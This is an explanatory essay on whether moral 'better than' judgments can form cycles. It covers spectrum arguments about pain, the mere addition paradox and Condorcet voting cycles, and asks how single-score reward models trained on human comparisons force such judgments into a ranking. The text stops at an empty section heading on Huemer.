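# Intransitive moral judgments and whether a learned model should force them into a ranking

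## Rankings, cycles and preference models

Moral judgments are intransitive when they don't produce a consistent ranking of the options from best to worst. In the simplest case, someone judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Philosophers disagree about whether such a set of judgments could be correct. Intransitivity also matters to AI developers, because they train language models partly on human comparisons, and the usual method gives every option a single score, which forces the options into a ranking.

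Suppose a housing officer has one flat to offer and three families on her list. She rates each family's need out of ten. The Allens score 5 and have waited three years, the Baileys score 6 and have waited two, and the Carters score 7 and have waited one. She thinks a one-point difference in need is too small to matter, so in that case she thinks it better to house the family that has waited longer. She thinks a two-point difference does matter, and then she thinks it better to house the family in greater need. She therefore judges it better to house the Allens than the Baileys, the Baileys than the Carters, and the Carters than the Allens. She has a respectable reason for each judgment, but whichever family she picks, she thinks it would have been better to pick another.

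Cases like this raise the question of whether "better than" can itself run in a circle, or whether at least one of the officer's judgments must be mistaken. They also raise the question of whether a model that learns from people with circular judgments should reproduce the circle or settle on an order and overrule at least one of those judgments. Answering the first question would not settle the second. If "better than" cannot run in a circle, someone still has to work out which judgment to drop. If it can, a system that has to act still needs some way to choose.

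### Transitivity, completeness and cycles

Here, one outcome is "better than" another if it is better all things considered. Housing the Allens is better than housing the Baileys on waiting time but worse on need, and the definitions below concern the overall judgment after weighing both.

"Better than" is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, states the principle for anything that can bear value, including lives and experiences as well as outcomes. Asymmetry is a more modest requirement, which means that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), writers on the logic of preference usually treat asymmetry as part of what "better" means, whereas transitivity is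 controversial. Completeness means that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good.

A cycle is a series of options in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Transitivity and asymmetry together rule out cycles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then by transitivity A is better than C, and by asymmetry C is not better than A. Applying transitivity repeatedly rules out longer cycles in the same way.

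Transitivity can fail without a cycle. A might be better than B, and B better than C, while A and C are not comparable. Nebel allows for this possibility but thinks the most powerful arguments against transitivity involve apparent cycles. The main ones are the spectrum arguments of Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, which move by small steps between two very different outcomes.

"Equally good" can also fail to be transitive. In an old example, a thousand cups of coffee contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each cup one grain more than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she counts each as equal to the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If "equally good" were transitive, she would have to count those two as equal too. Her preferences do not form a cycle, because she never strictly prefers a sweeter cup to a less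 sweet one. But the housing officer's cycle depends on something similar, because she twice ignores a one-point difference in need and then counts the two-point difference they add up to.

A ranking places every option above, below or level with every other and has no cycles, so the comparisons behind it are complete and transitive. A partial order also has no cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked.

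### Why scores need a ranking

We can number a finite set of options so that a higher number always means a better option, and equal numbers always mean equally good ones, if and only if the comparisons are complete and transitive. Transitivity here covers ties as well as strict betterness. Dean (2015) states this standard result in economics as a theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes for doctoral students.

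The conditions are necessary because comparisons that match numbers must share two properties of numbers. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z. For the housing officer, the Allens' number would have to exceed the Baileys', the Baileys' the Carters', and the Carters' the Allens', which would make the Allens' number larger than itself.

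To show that the conditions are also sufficient, we can number each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's count is higher, because it includes A and B's does not. Completeness ensures that these cases cover every pair. If the officer had decided that need always settles the matter, the Carters would get 3, the Baileys 2 and the Allens 1. Only the order of these numbers matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would represent her ranking equally well.

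When judgments don't form a ranking, the problem with assigning numbers to them depends on which condition fails. With a partial order, some assignment of numbers respects every comparison the person has made. But the numbers also compare the pairs she left unranked, and, as Dean points out, someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell whether a higher one reflects a comparison she made. With a cycle, every assignment of numbers contradicts at least one of her comparisons.

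### Four situations that look alike

People apply the word "intransitive" to several quite different situations, and the right response to one may be wrong for another.

The claim that the value of outcomes is cyclic is about the outcomes themselves, and would be true or false whatever anybody thought of them. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a preference belongs to an agent, while "X is better than Y" in the objective sense does not. If housing the Allens, the Baileys and the Carters formed a cycle of value, a colleague who ranked the three families would be wrong about at least one pair.

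A cycle in one person's judgments may reflect a cycle in value, or it may come from a mistake. A non-moral example from the philosopher George Schumm, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how easily a cycle arises. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other colours seem equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball. But her judgments of single colours are already intransitive. She finds the red ball in box 3 as attractive as the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, yet she prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, which is the same problem as in the coffee example. The encyclopedia's conclusion is that such examples can show that actual people have cyclic preferences,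 but not that an ideally rational person could have them, since the pattern might come from irrationality, ignorance or poor discrimination.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle even when no individual member's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the smallest example, in which three people each rank three options and a majority vote decides each pair.

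| Pair | Person 1 ranks A, B, C | Person 2 ranks B, C, A | Person 3 ranks C, A, B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

Each person here has transitive preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A different voting rule can rule out such cycles only by giving up something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with several people and at least three options, no procedure can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three modest-looking conditions: the group ranking must follow any unanimous preference, must not simply follow one person's preferences, and must compare two options using only how people rank those two.

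Condorcet's example matters for machine learning because developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and each person may judge only some of the pairs. A cycle in the pooled totals therefore does not show that any individual made cyclic judgments. To test for individual cycles, researchers need repeated choices from the same person and statistical tests that distinguish a stable cycle from wavering.

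Finally, two options may be unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between two equally successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer ought to make law the better choice. But to many people, the better-paid legal career seems better than the original legal career and still not better than the clarinettist's.

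Those judgments contain no cycle, but forced choices can create one. If the person must pick one option from each pair, she will take the better-paid legal career over the original one, because that comparison is clear. With nothing to guide her on the other two pairs, she may happen to pick the original legal career over the clarinet, and the clarinet over the better-paid legal career. Her picks then form a cycle, although she never judged the clarinet better than anything. Someone who sees only the picks cannot distinguish her from the housing officer, who sincerely holds all three of her own judgments.

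### How a preference model learns from choices

A preference model is a learned model that predicts which of two options people will choose or judge better. For language models, the options are two written answers to the same prompt. Developers have a person pick the better answer, and they repeat this for many prompts. Moral comparisons take the same form, such as a choice between an answer that recommends housing the Allens and one that recommends housing the Carters.

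The commonest kind of preference model is a single-score model, also called a scalar reward model. It gives each option one number and compares options only by those numbers. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, developers take a language model and add a small final component that reads the prompt and the answer and returns one score. To turn two scores into a prediction they use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

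$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/1.33, or roughly 75 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The size of that difference affects the probability, so these scores carry more information than the housing officer's 3, 2 and 1, which show only the order.

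The model starts with poor scores and improves them through training. For each recorded choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.29 if the person chose A and about 1.39 if she chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the recorded choices, which tends to raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones. Because the score depends on the text, the trained model can also score answers that no person has compared.

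In Lambert's account, the formula assumes that each option has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. If a quarter of people choose B over A, the model can fit their choices by keeping the two scores fairly close, but it can't record whether those people clicked carelessly or held a considered minority view.

The scores also make the predictions for different pairs depend on each other. If an option C has a score of −0.1, the model predicts that 75 per cent of people prefer B to C. The scores of A and C then differ by 2.2, so the model must predict that 90 per cent prefer A to C. If most people in fact prefer C to A, the model must get at least one of the three majorities wrong.

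Developers use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores stand in for the people who made the original choices, so if the scores misstate a comparison, the language model is trained on that error.

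## How spectrum arguments produce a cycle

The housing officer can easily escape her cycle by giving every point of need the same weight, instead of ignoring single points. Her judgments will then form a ranking. Spectrum arguments lead to cycles that are harder to escape, because most people find every judgment in them compelling.

The best-known spectrum arguments compare periods of pain in one person's life. They start with a short, extreme pain, and at each step the pain gets a little milder and lasts much longer. In the adjacent comparisons, between neighbouring outcomes, each outcome seems worse than the one before. But in the endpoint comparison, between the first outcome and the last, the last seems better.

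### Rachels's headaches

Rachels's 1998 doctoral dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, gives a version in which no pain lasts longer than a day. It describes nine headaches. The first is an agonising migraine that lasts five minutes. Each later headache is somewhat milder than the one before and lasts about twice as long. The ninth lasts a day, and each moment of it is only slightly worse than being unconscious.

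Rachels judges each headache worse than the one before, because he thinks that doubling a headache's length outweighs making it somewhat milder. Eight such steps lead from the migraine to the day-long headache. But he denies that the day-long headache is worse than the migraine, and most of the migraine sufferers he asked preferred the day-long headache. To leave only intensity and duration to compare, he stipulates that a person with a shorter headache spends the rest of the day unconscious, so she gains nothing by getting back to normal life sooner, and that nobody suffers from dreading the pain to come.

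Transitivity fails here if the day-long headache is not worse than the migraine, but a cycle forms only if the headache is better. Rachels believes that some series of outcomes form cycles, and the migraine sufferers' preferences support this view.

The short durations make these headaches easy to imagine, but they also leave room to doubt that every step makes the pain worse. The day-long headache lasts 288 times as long as the migraine. Suppose someone measures how bad a pain is by multiplying its intensity by its duration, and she thinks the worst migraine pain is more than 288 times as intense as the mildest headache. By her measure, the migraine is worse than the day-long headache, so at least one of the eight steps must be an improvement.

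In a second example, Rachels uses much longer periods to make the steps harder to doubt. He describes 26 lives, A to Z. Life A contains a year of excruciating agony, and life B contains 100 years of slightly less intense pain. Each later life contains slightly milder pain that lasts 100 times as long, until life Z contains 10^50 years of pain that is barely worse than unconsciousness. It is hard to deny that a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight cut in intensity. But nobody can picture 10^50 years, so a critic can say that people prefer Z to A only because they fail to grasp how bad Z would be in total. Rachels doesn't find this convincing, but he admits he has no argument against it, and he considers the headaches the better example for that reason.

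### The three premises

Temkin has published similar examples. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, finds three general claims behind his and Rachels's cases:

1. However intense and however long an unpleasant experience is, it is better than one that is a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. There is a spectrum of distinguishable unpleasant experiences, which runs from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
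3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant length of time.

To show how widely people accept the first and third claims, Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reports two questions he asks lecture audiences. He first asks which would be better for you or someone you love, a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He then asks about two lives that may both be very long. In one, the person gets fifteen mosquito bites a month and also endures two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill removes the memory and no other harm remains. In the other, the person gets sixteen mosquito bites a month and is not tortured.

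At a lecture to about forty people, everyone chose the shorter pain on the first question. On the second, all but one chose the extra mosquito bite, however long the two lives might last. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked gave the same answers.

These are a lecturer's estimates of how his audiences voted, not results from a controlled experiment. The first question also leaves out how intense the two pains are. People answer without asking, and Temkin takes this as a sign that they accept the trade-off at every level of pain. But people may agree to a general rule without having thought about every case it covers, and they might make an exception when both pains are very mild.

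Rachels admits that this exception is tempting, but replies that even the mildest pains in his series are worse than being unconscious. If a pain is that bad, he thinks, it is obviously worth making it slightly more intense to cut its duration by 99 per cent.

The argument also works only if the series reaches mild discomfort in a finite number of steps. Carlson reports that Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the first two claims do not guarantee this. They compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he always has some distance left to cover. Suppose extreme pain has an intensity of 10 and mild discomfort an intensity of 2. If the cut in intensity that people will accept keeps shrinking, the series might run 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 2 each time. Every step could make things worse without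 the series ever reaching 2, and the three claims would then be compatible with transitivity.

Carlson replies that the objection depends on letting the cuts shrink forever. The first claim could instead be that some fixed cut, however small, is acceptable at every level of pain. Repeating a fixed cut will reach mild discomfort in a finite number of steps, and Carlson finds this version of the claim just as plausible. He adds that people probably cannot distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

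### A cycle of five lives

A smaller example with invented numbers shows where the contradiction arises. In it, five lives are equally long and differ only in the period of pain each contains.

| Life | Intensity of pain | Years of pain | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| P2 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| P3 | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| P4 | 4 | 27 | 108 |
| P5 | 2 | 81 | 162 |

At each step the intensity falls by two points and the duration triples. Suppose someone thinks the extra years outweigh the milder pain at every step. She then judges P1 better than P2, P2 better than P3, P3 better than P4, and P4 better than P5. But when she compares the two ends, she judges P5, 81 years of mild discomfort, better than P1, a year of torture.

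These five judgments cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive. P1 is better than P2 and P2 is better than P3, so P1 is better than P3. P3 is better than P4 and P4 is better than P5, so by the same reasoning P1 is better than P5. By asymmetry, P5 is then not better than P1, which contradicts her endpoint judgment.

The last column of the table multiplies each pain's intensity by its duration. If that product measures how bad the pain is, P1 is the least bad life, with a total of 10, and P5 is the worst, with 162. This ranking matches all four adjacent judgments but contradicts the endpoint judgment. Ranking by intensity alone makes P5 the best life and P1 the worst, which matches the endpoint judgment but contradicts all four adjacent ones. Other formulas might contradict a different judgment, but no formula that gives each life a single number can match all five, because the judgments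 form a cycle.

According to Temkin, people roughly multiply intensity by duration when they compare neighbouring pains on the spectrum, but not when they compare torture with mild discomfort.

Real spectrum arguments use many more steps than this. A drop from 10 to 8 is large enough that someone could reasonably doubt that tripling the duration outweighs it. With cuts of 0.1, it would take 80 steps to get from 10 to 2, and each step would be much harder to reject. If the duration still tripled every time, the last life would contain about 1.5 × 10^38 years of pain.

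The durations need not grow so fast. A version that Nebel adapts from Rachels has 26 lives, and the duration only doubles at each step. The first life contains a year of agony, and the last contains 2^25 years (about 33.5 million) of pain like that of a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite.

### Pleasures, populations and headaches

The same pattern appears in reverse with pleasure. Rachels starts with a year of ecstasy, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pleasure, then 10,000 years of slightly less intense pleasure again. The series ends with 10^50 years of experience barely better than unconsciousness, which he describes as "the pleasures of muzak and potatoes". Each outcome seems better than the one before, but the last does not seem better than the first. A solution to the pain version that relies on something special about torture would therefore not solve this one.

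A spectrum argument can also vary the number of people instead of duration. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, describes a series of populations, within each of which everyone is equally well off. Each population is twice as large as the one before, and its members are slightly less well off. Each step looks like an improvement because many more people have good lives. But the series ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and many people deny that it is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that the enormous population would be better.

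Another version trades off the severity of a harm against the number of people who suffer it. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) starts from the common belief that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He then points out that enough lesser harms often seem worse than one greater harm. It is worse for billions of people to have mild headaches than for one person to mildly sprain an ankle, and worse for many people to sprain an ankle than for one person to break one. If the pattern continues up the scale, some number of mutilations will be worse than one death. The chain then runs from one death, through ever larger numbers of ever smaller harms, to a vast number of mild headaches.

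Norcross also gives a shorter cycle with only three outcomes:

- It is better for one person to die than for a million people to break a leg.
- It is better for a million people to break a leg than for ten billion people to have a mild headache.
- It is better for ten billion people to have a mild headache than for one person to die.

Norcross would sooner doubt the third judgment than give up transitivity.

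Temkin defends his arguments by pointing out that spreading the harms over many people avoids the need for impossibly long lives, since everyone can suffer at the same time. But because no one person bears all ten billion headaches, someone might accept that small harms add up within a life, where one person bears them all, and still deny that they add up in the same way across people.

### Why small steps don't make it a sorites argument

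Because spectrum arguments rely on small steps, they resemble what philosophers call sorites arguments. For example, losing one hair never seems to make someone bald. If it never does, then a person with a full head of hair could lose every hair without becoming bald, which is absurd. Most people assume that something is wrong with this argument, even if they can't say what, and a critic might dismiss spectrum arguments in the same way.

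The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 paper *The puzzle of the self-torturer* describes a well-known cycle of preferences. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one, but he may never turn it down. He receives $10,000 each time he turns it up. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so turning up the dial always seems worthwhile. But the high settings are extremely painful, and once he reached them he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He therefore prefers each setting to the one before, yet prefers the first setting to the last.

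Quinn's conclusion was about the man's preferences, but Norcross considers whether the example also shows that "better than" is not transitive. If the man really is just as comfortable at each setting as at the one before, each step makes him $10,000 richer and no worse off in any respect, so each step is better for him.

Norcross doubts that the man is just as comfortable at each setting as at the one before. The man is not screaming at setting 0 but is screaming loudly at setting 1,000. If no step changed his behaviour, he would not be screaming at 1,000, so some steps must make a difference, even if he cannot detect it by comparing neighbouring settings.

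This objection does not apply to Rachels's argument, because Rachels never claims that a step makes no difference. In the five-life example, the pain in P2 is noticeably milder than the pain in P1 and lasts two years longer. The person who prefers P1 has noticed both changes and judges that the extra years matter more. Rachels also denies that the nine-headache example is a sorites argument, because each change in intensity matters and each headache is worse than the last.

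His reply shows that the steps are not like losing a single hair, but vagueness could still play a part. There may be no sharp point at which a pain stops being severe enough to count as torture, and the endpoint judgment may depend on whether it does count. Nebel tentatively concludes that spectrum arguments are sorites paradoxes after all, and his proposal is another attempt to reject a premise.

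### History and the mere addition cases

People held the endpoint judgment long before anyone used it against transitivity. Rachels cites the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney, who held that no amount of moderate pain could be as bad as torture. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that even cautious people do not act on this view, since they refuse to accept huge amounts of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. Rachels thinks this shows little, because people tend to ignore small risks. J. M. E. McTaggart later discussed a similar comparison involving pleasure. In Temkin's version, a flourishing human life of a million years is better than an oyster-like existence of any length.

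According to Carlson, examples with roughly the structure of a spectrum argument go back at least to a 1936 article by the economist Roy Harrod, but Harrod did not explicitly conclude that "better than" fails to be transitive. Temkin credits a 1993 work by Rachels with the first spectrum argument for that conclusion. In 1996 Temkin published a version that starts with two years of torture and ends with a hangnail that lasts thousands of years, and he attributed the original example to Rachels. Rachels published his own account in 1998. For many years Temkin took such arguments to show that "better than" is not transitive. He now says, more cautiously, that they show that several attractive claims, including transitivity, are inconsistent with one another.

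Rachels had started thinking about the subject because of a 1987 article by Temkin, which drew on a different kind of example that Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox. Persson describes three populations, which are easier to compare with some invented numbers. In population A, ten billion people each have a well-being of 100. Population A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus ten billion others at 40, whose lives are still well worth living. Population B contains all twenty billion people at 75.

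A+ seems better than A, because the original people lose nothing and total well-being rises from 1,000 billion to 1,400 billion. A+ is unequal, but only because it adds people with good lives, and many people do not count that kind of inequality as a flaw. B seems better than A+, because it is equal and has a higher total of 1,500 billion. But B does not seem better than A, because nobody in B has a life as good as the lives in A, and the higher total may not make up for this loss. If B is worse than A, the three populations form a cycle.

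This cycle arises because different considerations are relevant to different pairs. Inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with B, where the same people are equally well off, but not when we compare it with A, where half of those people do not exist. Temkin calls a principle "essentially comparative" if the factors that matter "may vary depending on the alternatives being compared" (quoted in Dancy 2005, *Essentially Comparative Concepts*).

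The pain cases do not work like this, at least on the surface. Intensity and duration are relevant to every comparison, whether of P1 with P2 or of P1 with P5. Rachels's explanation is that differences in intensity always matter, but matter far more once they become large enough. Persson also doubts that "better than" is transitive, but he finds it hard to see how the same two factors could favour the more intense pain at every step and yet favour P5 over P1. The eight-point difference in intensity between P1 and P5 is just the sum of the four two-point differences between neighbours, and the same person has already judged each of those too small to outweigh the extra years.

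## Whether "better than" can fail to be transitive

Temkin explains how all five judgments about P1 to P5 could be correct. He suggests that an outcome's value may not be fixed, because what matters about the outcome can depend on what we compare it with. If he is right, "better than" may not be transitive. His critics reply that comparison-dependent value would not lead to cycles, or that the meaning of "better" and the nature of goodness rule out cycles.

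### Temkin's two views of value

On what Temkin calls the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on that outcome's own features. To evaluate P2, we would consider its three years of pain at intensity 8 and anything else in that life that matters, but we would not need to know anything about P1 or P5. Weighing P2's features might be complicated and might give only a rough answer. Temkin thinks it natural to represent the answer as a number on a single scale, or as a range of numbers if it is rough. One outcome is then better than another if its number is higher.

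Transitivity follows, because "is a higher number than" is transitive. Temkin points out that two other attractive principles also follow. One is that whether P1 is better than P2 cannot depend on whether P3 is also available. The other is that if two outcomes are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other.

On the essentially comparative view, which features of an outcome count, and how much, can depend on what it is compared with, as with inequality in the mere addition cases. In the pain cases, Temkin thinks people weigh intensity and duration by different principles in different comparisons. When two pains differ slightly in intensity and greatly in duration, people roughly compare total pain. But they judge a pain that would badly damage a life to be worse than one that would barely affect it, however long the mild pain lasts.

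Applied to the five lives, the two principles produce this pattern:

| Comparison | Difference in intensity | What decides | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 or P2 | 2 | Total pain, 10 against 24 | P1 |
| P2 or P3 | 2 | Total pain, 24 against 54 | P2 |
| P3 or P4 | 2 | Total pain, 54 against 108 | P3 |
| P4 or P5 | 2 | Total pain, 108 against 162 | P4 |
| P5 or P1 | 8 | Intensity, 2 against 10 | P5 |

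P1 is better than P2 because it contains less pain in total, and worse than P5 because its pain is much more intense. If each principle is right for its own comparisons, all five results are correct and the lives form a cycle.

In the table, intensity decides only when the difference is at least eight points. Lowering this threshold would not prevent a cycle. If intensity decided whenever the difference was four points or more, P3 would be better than P1, and the first three lives would already form a cycle.

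Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, objects that neither principle is essentially comparative. Each principle gives a ranking when applied to every pair, and the cycle appears only when someone combines them. Horta therefore thinks the cycle shows that our intuitions conflict, not that value has an unusual structure.

Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, answers that the principles would contradict each other only if they implied different rankings of the same pair. They don't, because each applies only to certain pairs. Total pain is the right standard for comparing P1 with P2, but not for comparing P1 with P5. He compares "better than" with "is in love with". John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim. Nobody finds this contradictory, because we don't expect love to be transitive.

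This reply shows that the five judgments are consistent if "better than" is not transitive, but it doesn't show that "better than" is more like love than like "heavier than". Temkin also needs a reason why total pain should no longer determine which life is better when the difference in intensity is large. His reason is that torture damages a life in a way that mild discomfort does not. But whether a life contains such damage depends on that life alone, so a supporter of the internal aspects view can include it in the life's score. She would then have to say that, at some step, the later life is better because its pain is no longer severe enough to do that damage.

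Horta also complains that giving up transitivity doesn't help anyone who has to choose one life from the whole series. Temkin largely agrees, but he points out that a claim can be unhelpful and still be true. He thinks that if the good has no structure that would let us answer such questions, we are better off knowing it.

### Whether comparison-dependent value leads to cycles

Different features can matter in different comparisons without producing a cycle. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face of axiological relativity*, imagines someone who wants to compare the volumes of objects but knows no formula for volume. If two objects are square-based prisms of the same height, she compares the edges of their bases. If they are made of the same material, she weighs them. If they are waterproof, she puts them in jars of water and sees which displaces more. Her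 test depends on the pair, but every test compares volume, so correct results cannot form a cycle.

Total pain and intensity might likewise be two imperfect guides to a single quantity, the badness of a life. In that case, at least one of the five results in the table is wrong. To defend the cycle, Temkin has to deny that this quantity exists.

Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that even that would not be enough. Suppose we call one person "clearly taller" than another if she is at least two inches taller, and otherwise leave the two unranked. Someone 62 inches tall is clearly taller than someone 60 inches tall, but someone 61 inches tall is unranked against both. People don't have degrees of "clear tallness" that settle every comparison, but "clearly taller than" is still transitive. Value could have the same structure, with some outcomes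 unranked and no cycles.

Handfield's main reply concerns the set of available alternatives. Temkin often suggests that how two outcomes compare depends on which outcomes are available. If so, Handfield argues, we should not ask simply whether one outcome is better than another. We should ask whether it is better given a particular set of alternatives, and we should keep that set the same when we test for transitivity. The three judgments in the mere addition cases then become:

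- A+ is better than A when only A+ and A are available.
- B is better than A+ when only B and A+ are available.
- A is better than B when only A and B are available.

Each judgment applies to a different set of alternatives, so together they don't violate transitivity within any one set. When all three populations are available, a transitive ranking of them may still be possible.

Handfield credits the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve with a related proposal, which defines each option partly by its alternative. "A when the alternative is A+" and "A when the alternative is B" would then be different options. The three judgments would involve six options, each appearing in only one comparison, so they could not form a cycle.

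Both proposals save transitivity by limiting what we can do with it. Temkin describes a buyer who has narrowed her search to seven cars. She test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the winner with a third car, and continues until one car is left after six comparisons. She is entitled to discard a car only if the comparison that ruled it out still holds when other cars are available. On Handfield's proposal, she can't assume this. He accepts this limitation and thinks Temkin exaggerates its importance. He thinks it matters more that every set of alternatives contains at least one option that is not worse than any other.

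A less familiar drawback is that adding an option can reverse a comparison between two others. If all three populations are available and B is the best, then B is better than A, although A is better than B when only those two are available. If A is the best instead, it is better than A+, which reverses the pairwise judgment about A and A+. Any ranking of the three without ties must reverse at least one of the pairwise judgments. Handfield advises against combining judgments that belong to different sets of alternatives.

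Handfield's reply may also commit us to saying that some outcomes are incommensurable. If the outcomes formed a ranking, we could number them, and the numbers would work much like the fixed values that the essentially comparative view rejects. He therefore suspects that anyone who holds this view must accept either cycles or incommensurability. He prefers incommensurability, partly because many philosophers already believe in it.

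Temkin sees this as less of a defense of transitivity than Handfield does. In his reply to Horta, he uses "nontransitive" both for cases where transitivity fails and for cases where it doesn't apply across different sets of alternatives. In either case, he says, we can no longer draw the conclusions we used to draw.

Handfield's reply is also less effective against spectrum arguments than against the mere addition cases. The rule in the table of five lives uses only the features of the two lives being compared, so adding P3 as an option gives nobody a reason to change her mind about P1 and P2. Handfield recognises that such a relation can form cycles. In an example he invents, mass decides between two objects if their heights differ by less than two inches, and height decides otherwise. The housing officer follows the same kind of rule, with waiting time in place of mass and need in place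 of height. Her judgments formed a cycle even though all three families were on her list from the start.

A defender of transitivity could insist that one of the five judgments about P1 to P5 becomes false when all five lives are available. But she would need a reason other than avoiding a cycle. Handfield doesn't rely on this argument. He mentions other philosophers who interpret spectrum cases as examples of incommensurability or indeterminacy.

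### Cycles with fixed values

The internal aspects view does not guarantee transitivity either, unless we add that value lies on a single scale. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that "better than" can form cycles even if each option's value never changes. In one of his examples, three philosophers receive scores for the depth, elegance and funniness of their work.

| Quality | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
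|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose one philosopher's work is better than another's if it scores higher on at least two of depth, elegance and funniness. Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. This is Condorcet's voting cycle with qualities in place of voters. Each philosopher's scores stay the same in every comparison, and the three qualities always count equally.

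Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule as a principle of value, because it ignores the size of the differences. Dina's ten-point lead over Fumi in depth counts for no more than Fumi's one-point lead in elegance. If we added the scores, Dina would come first with 11, followed by Ellie with 7 and Fumi with 3.

Temkin had linked failures of transitivity to the essentially comparative view alone. Replying to Persson, Temkin (2014) argued that nobody had yet described a plausible internal aspects view on which "better than" is not transitive. Muñoz's example is a coherent internal aspects view on which transitivity fails, though hardly a plausible one. A defender of transitivity therefore has to show that all the features that matter combine into one overall degree of goodness, not just that each outcome's features stay the same from one comparison to the next.

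### Broome's argument from the word "better"

According to the philosopher John Broome, the transitivity of "better than" is a matter of logic. "Better" is the comparative form of "good", just as "heavier" is the comparative form of "heavy". If a piano is heavier than a desk and the desk is heavier than a chair, the piano is heavier than the chair. We know this without weighing anything, because it follows from what "heavier" means. If every comparative works this way, no example could show that "better than" is not transitive. Someone who said that five lives form a cycle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first, would have either made a false judgment or misused the word "better". Temkin reports that Parfit, Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon once held this view too.

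Temkin allows that people can use "better than" in a sense that makes it transitive by definition. But he thinks another widely used sense matters more for deciding what to do. In this sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable than B, given all the factors relevant to that comparison. A definition cannot settle whether this relation is transitive, because that depends on the structure of the good. If Broome reserves the word "better" for a transitive relation, Temkin can still ask whether there could be most reason to rank P1 above P2, P2 above P3, P3 above P4, P4 above P5, and P5 above P1.

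Temkin can also challenge the general claim that all comparatives are transitive, using an example that Nebel attributes to the philosopher Ryan Wasserman. It starts with a head evenly covered in hair. At each step, the head gains many more hairs, but they become slightly less evenly spread. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the last has a large bald spot and seems less hairy than the first. If all these judgments are correct, "hairier than" is a comparative that is not transitive.

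A defender of Broome can say that one of the judgments about hair must be wrong, and many people will find this easier to accept than the same claim about torture. So the hair example doesn't refute Broome, but it does show why "heavier" may be a poor guide to "better". Weight varies along one dimension, whereas hairiness and the badness of a pain each depend on at least two, and the puzzling cases arise when one option is higher on one dimension and lower on another.

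### Huemer's arguments from degrees and bundles

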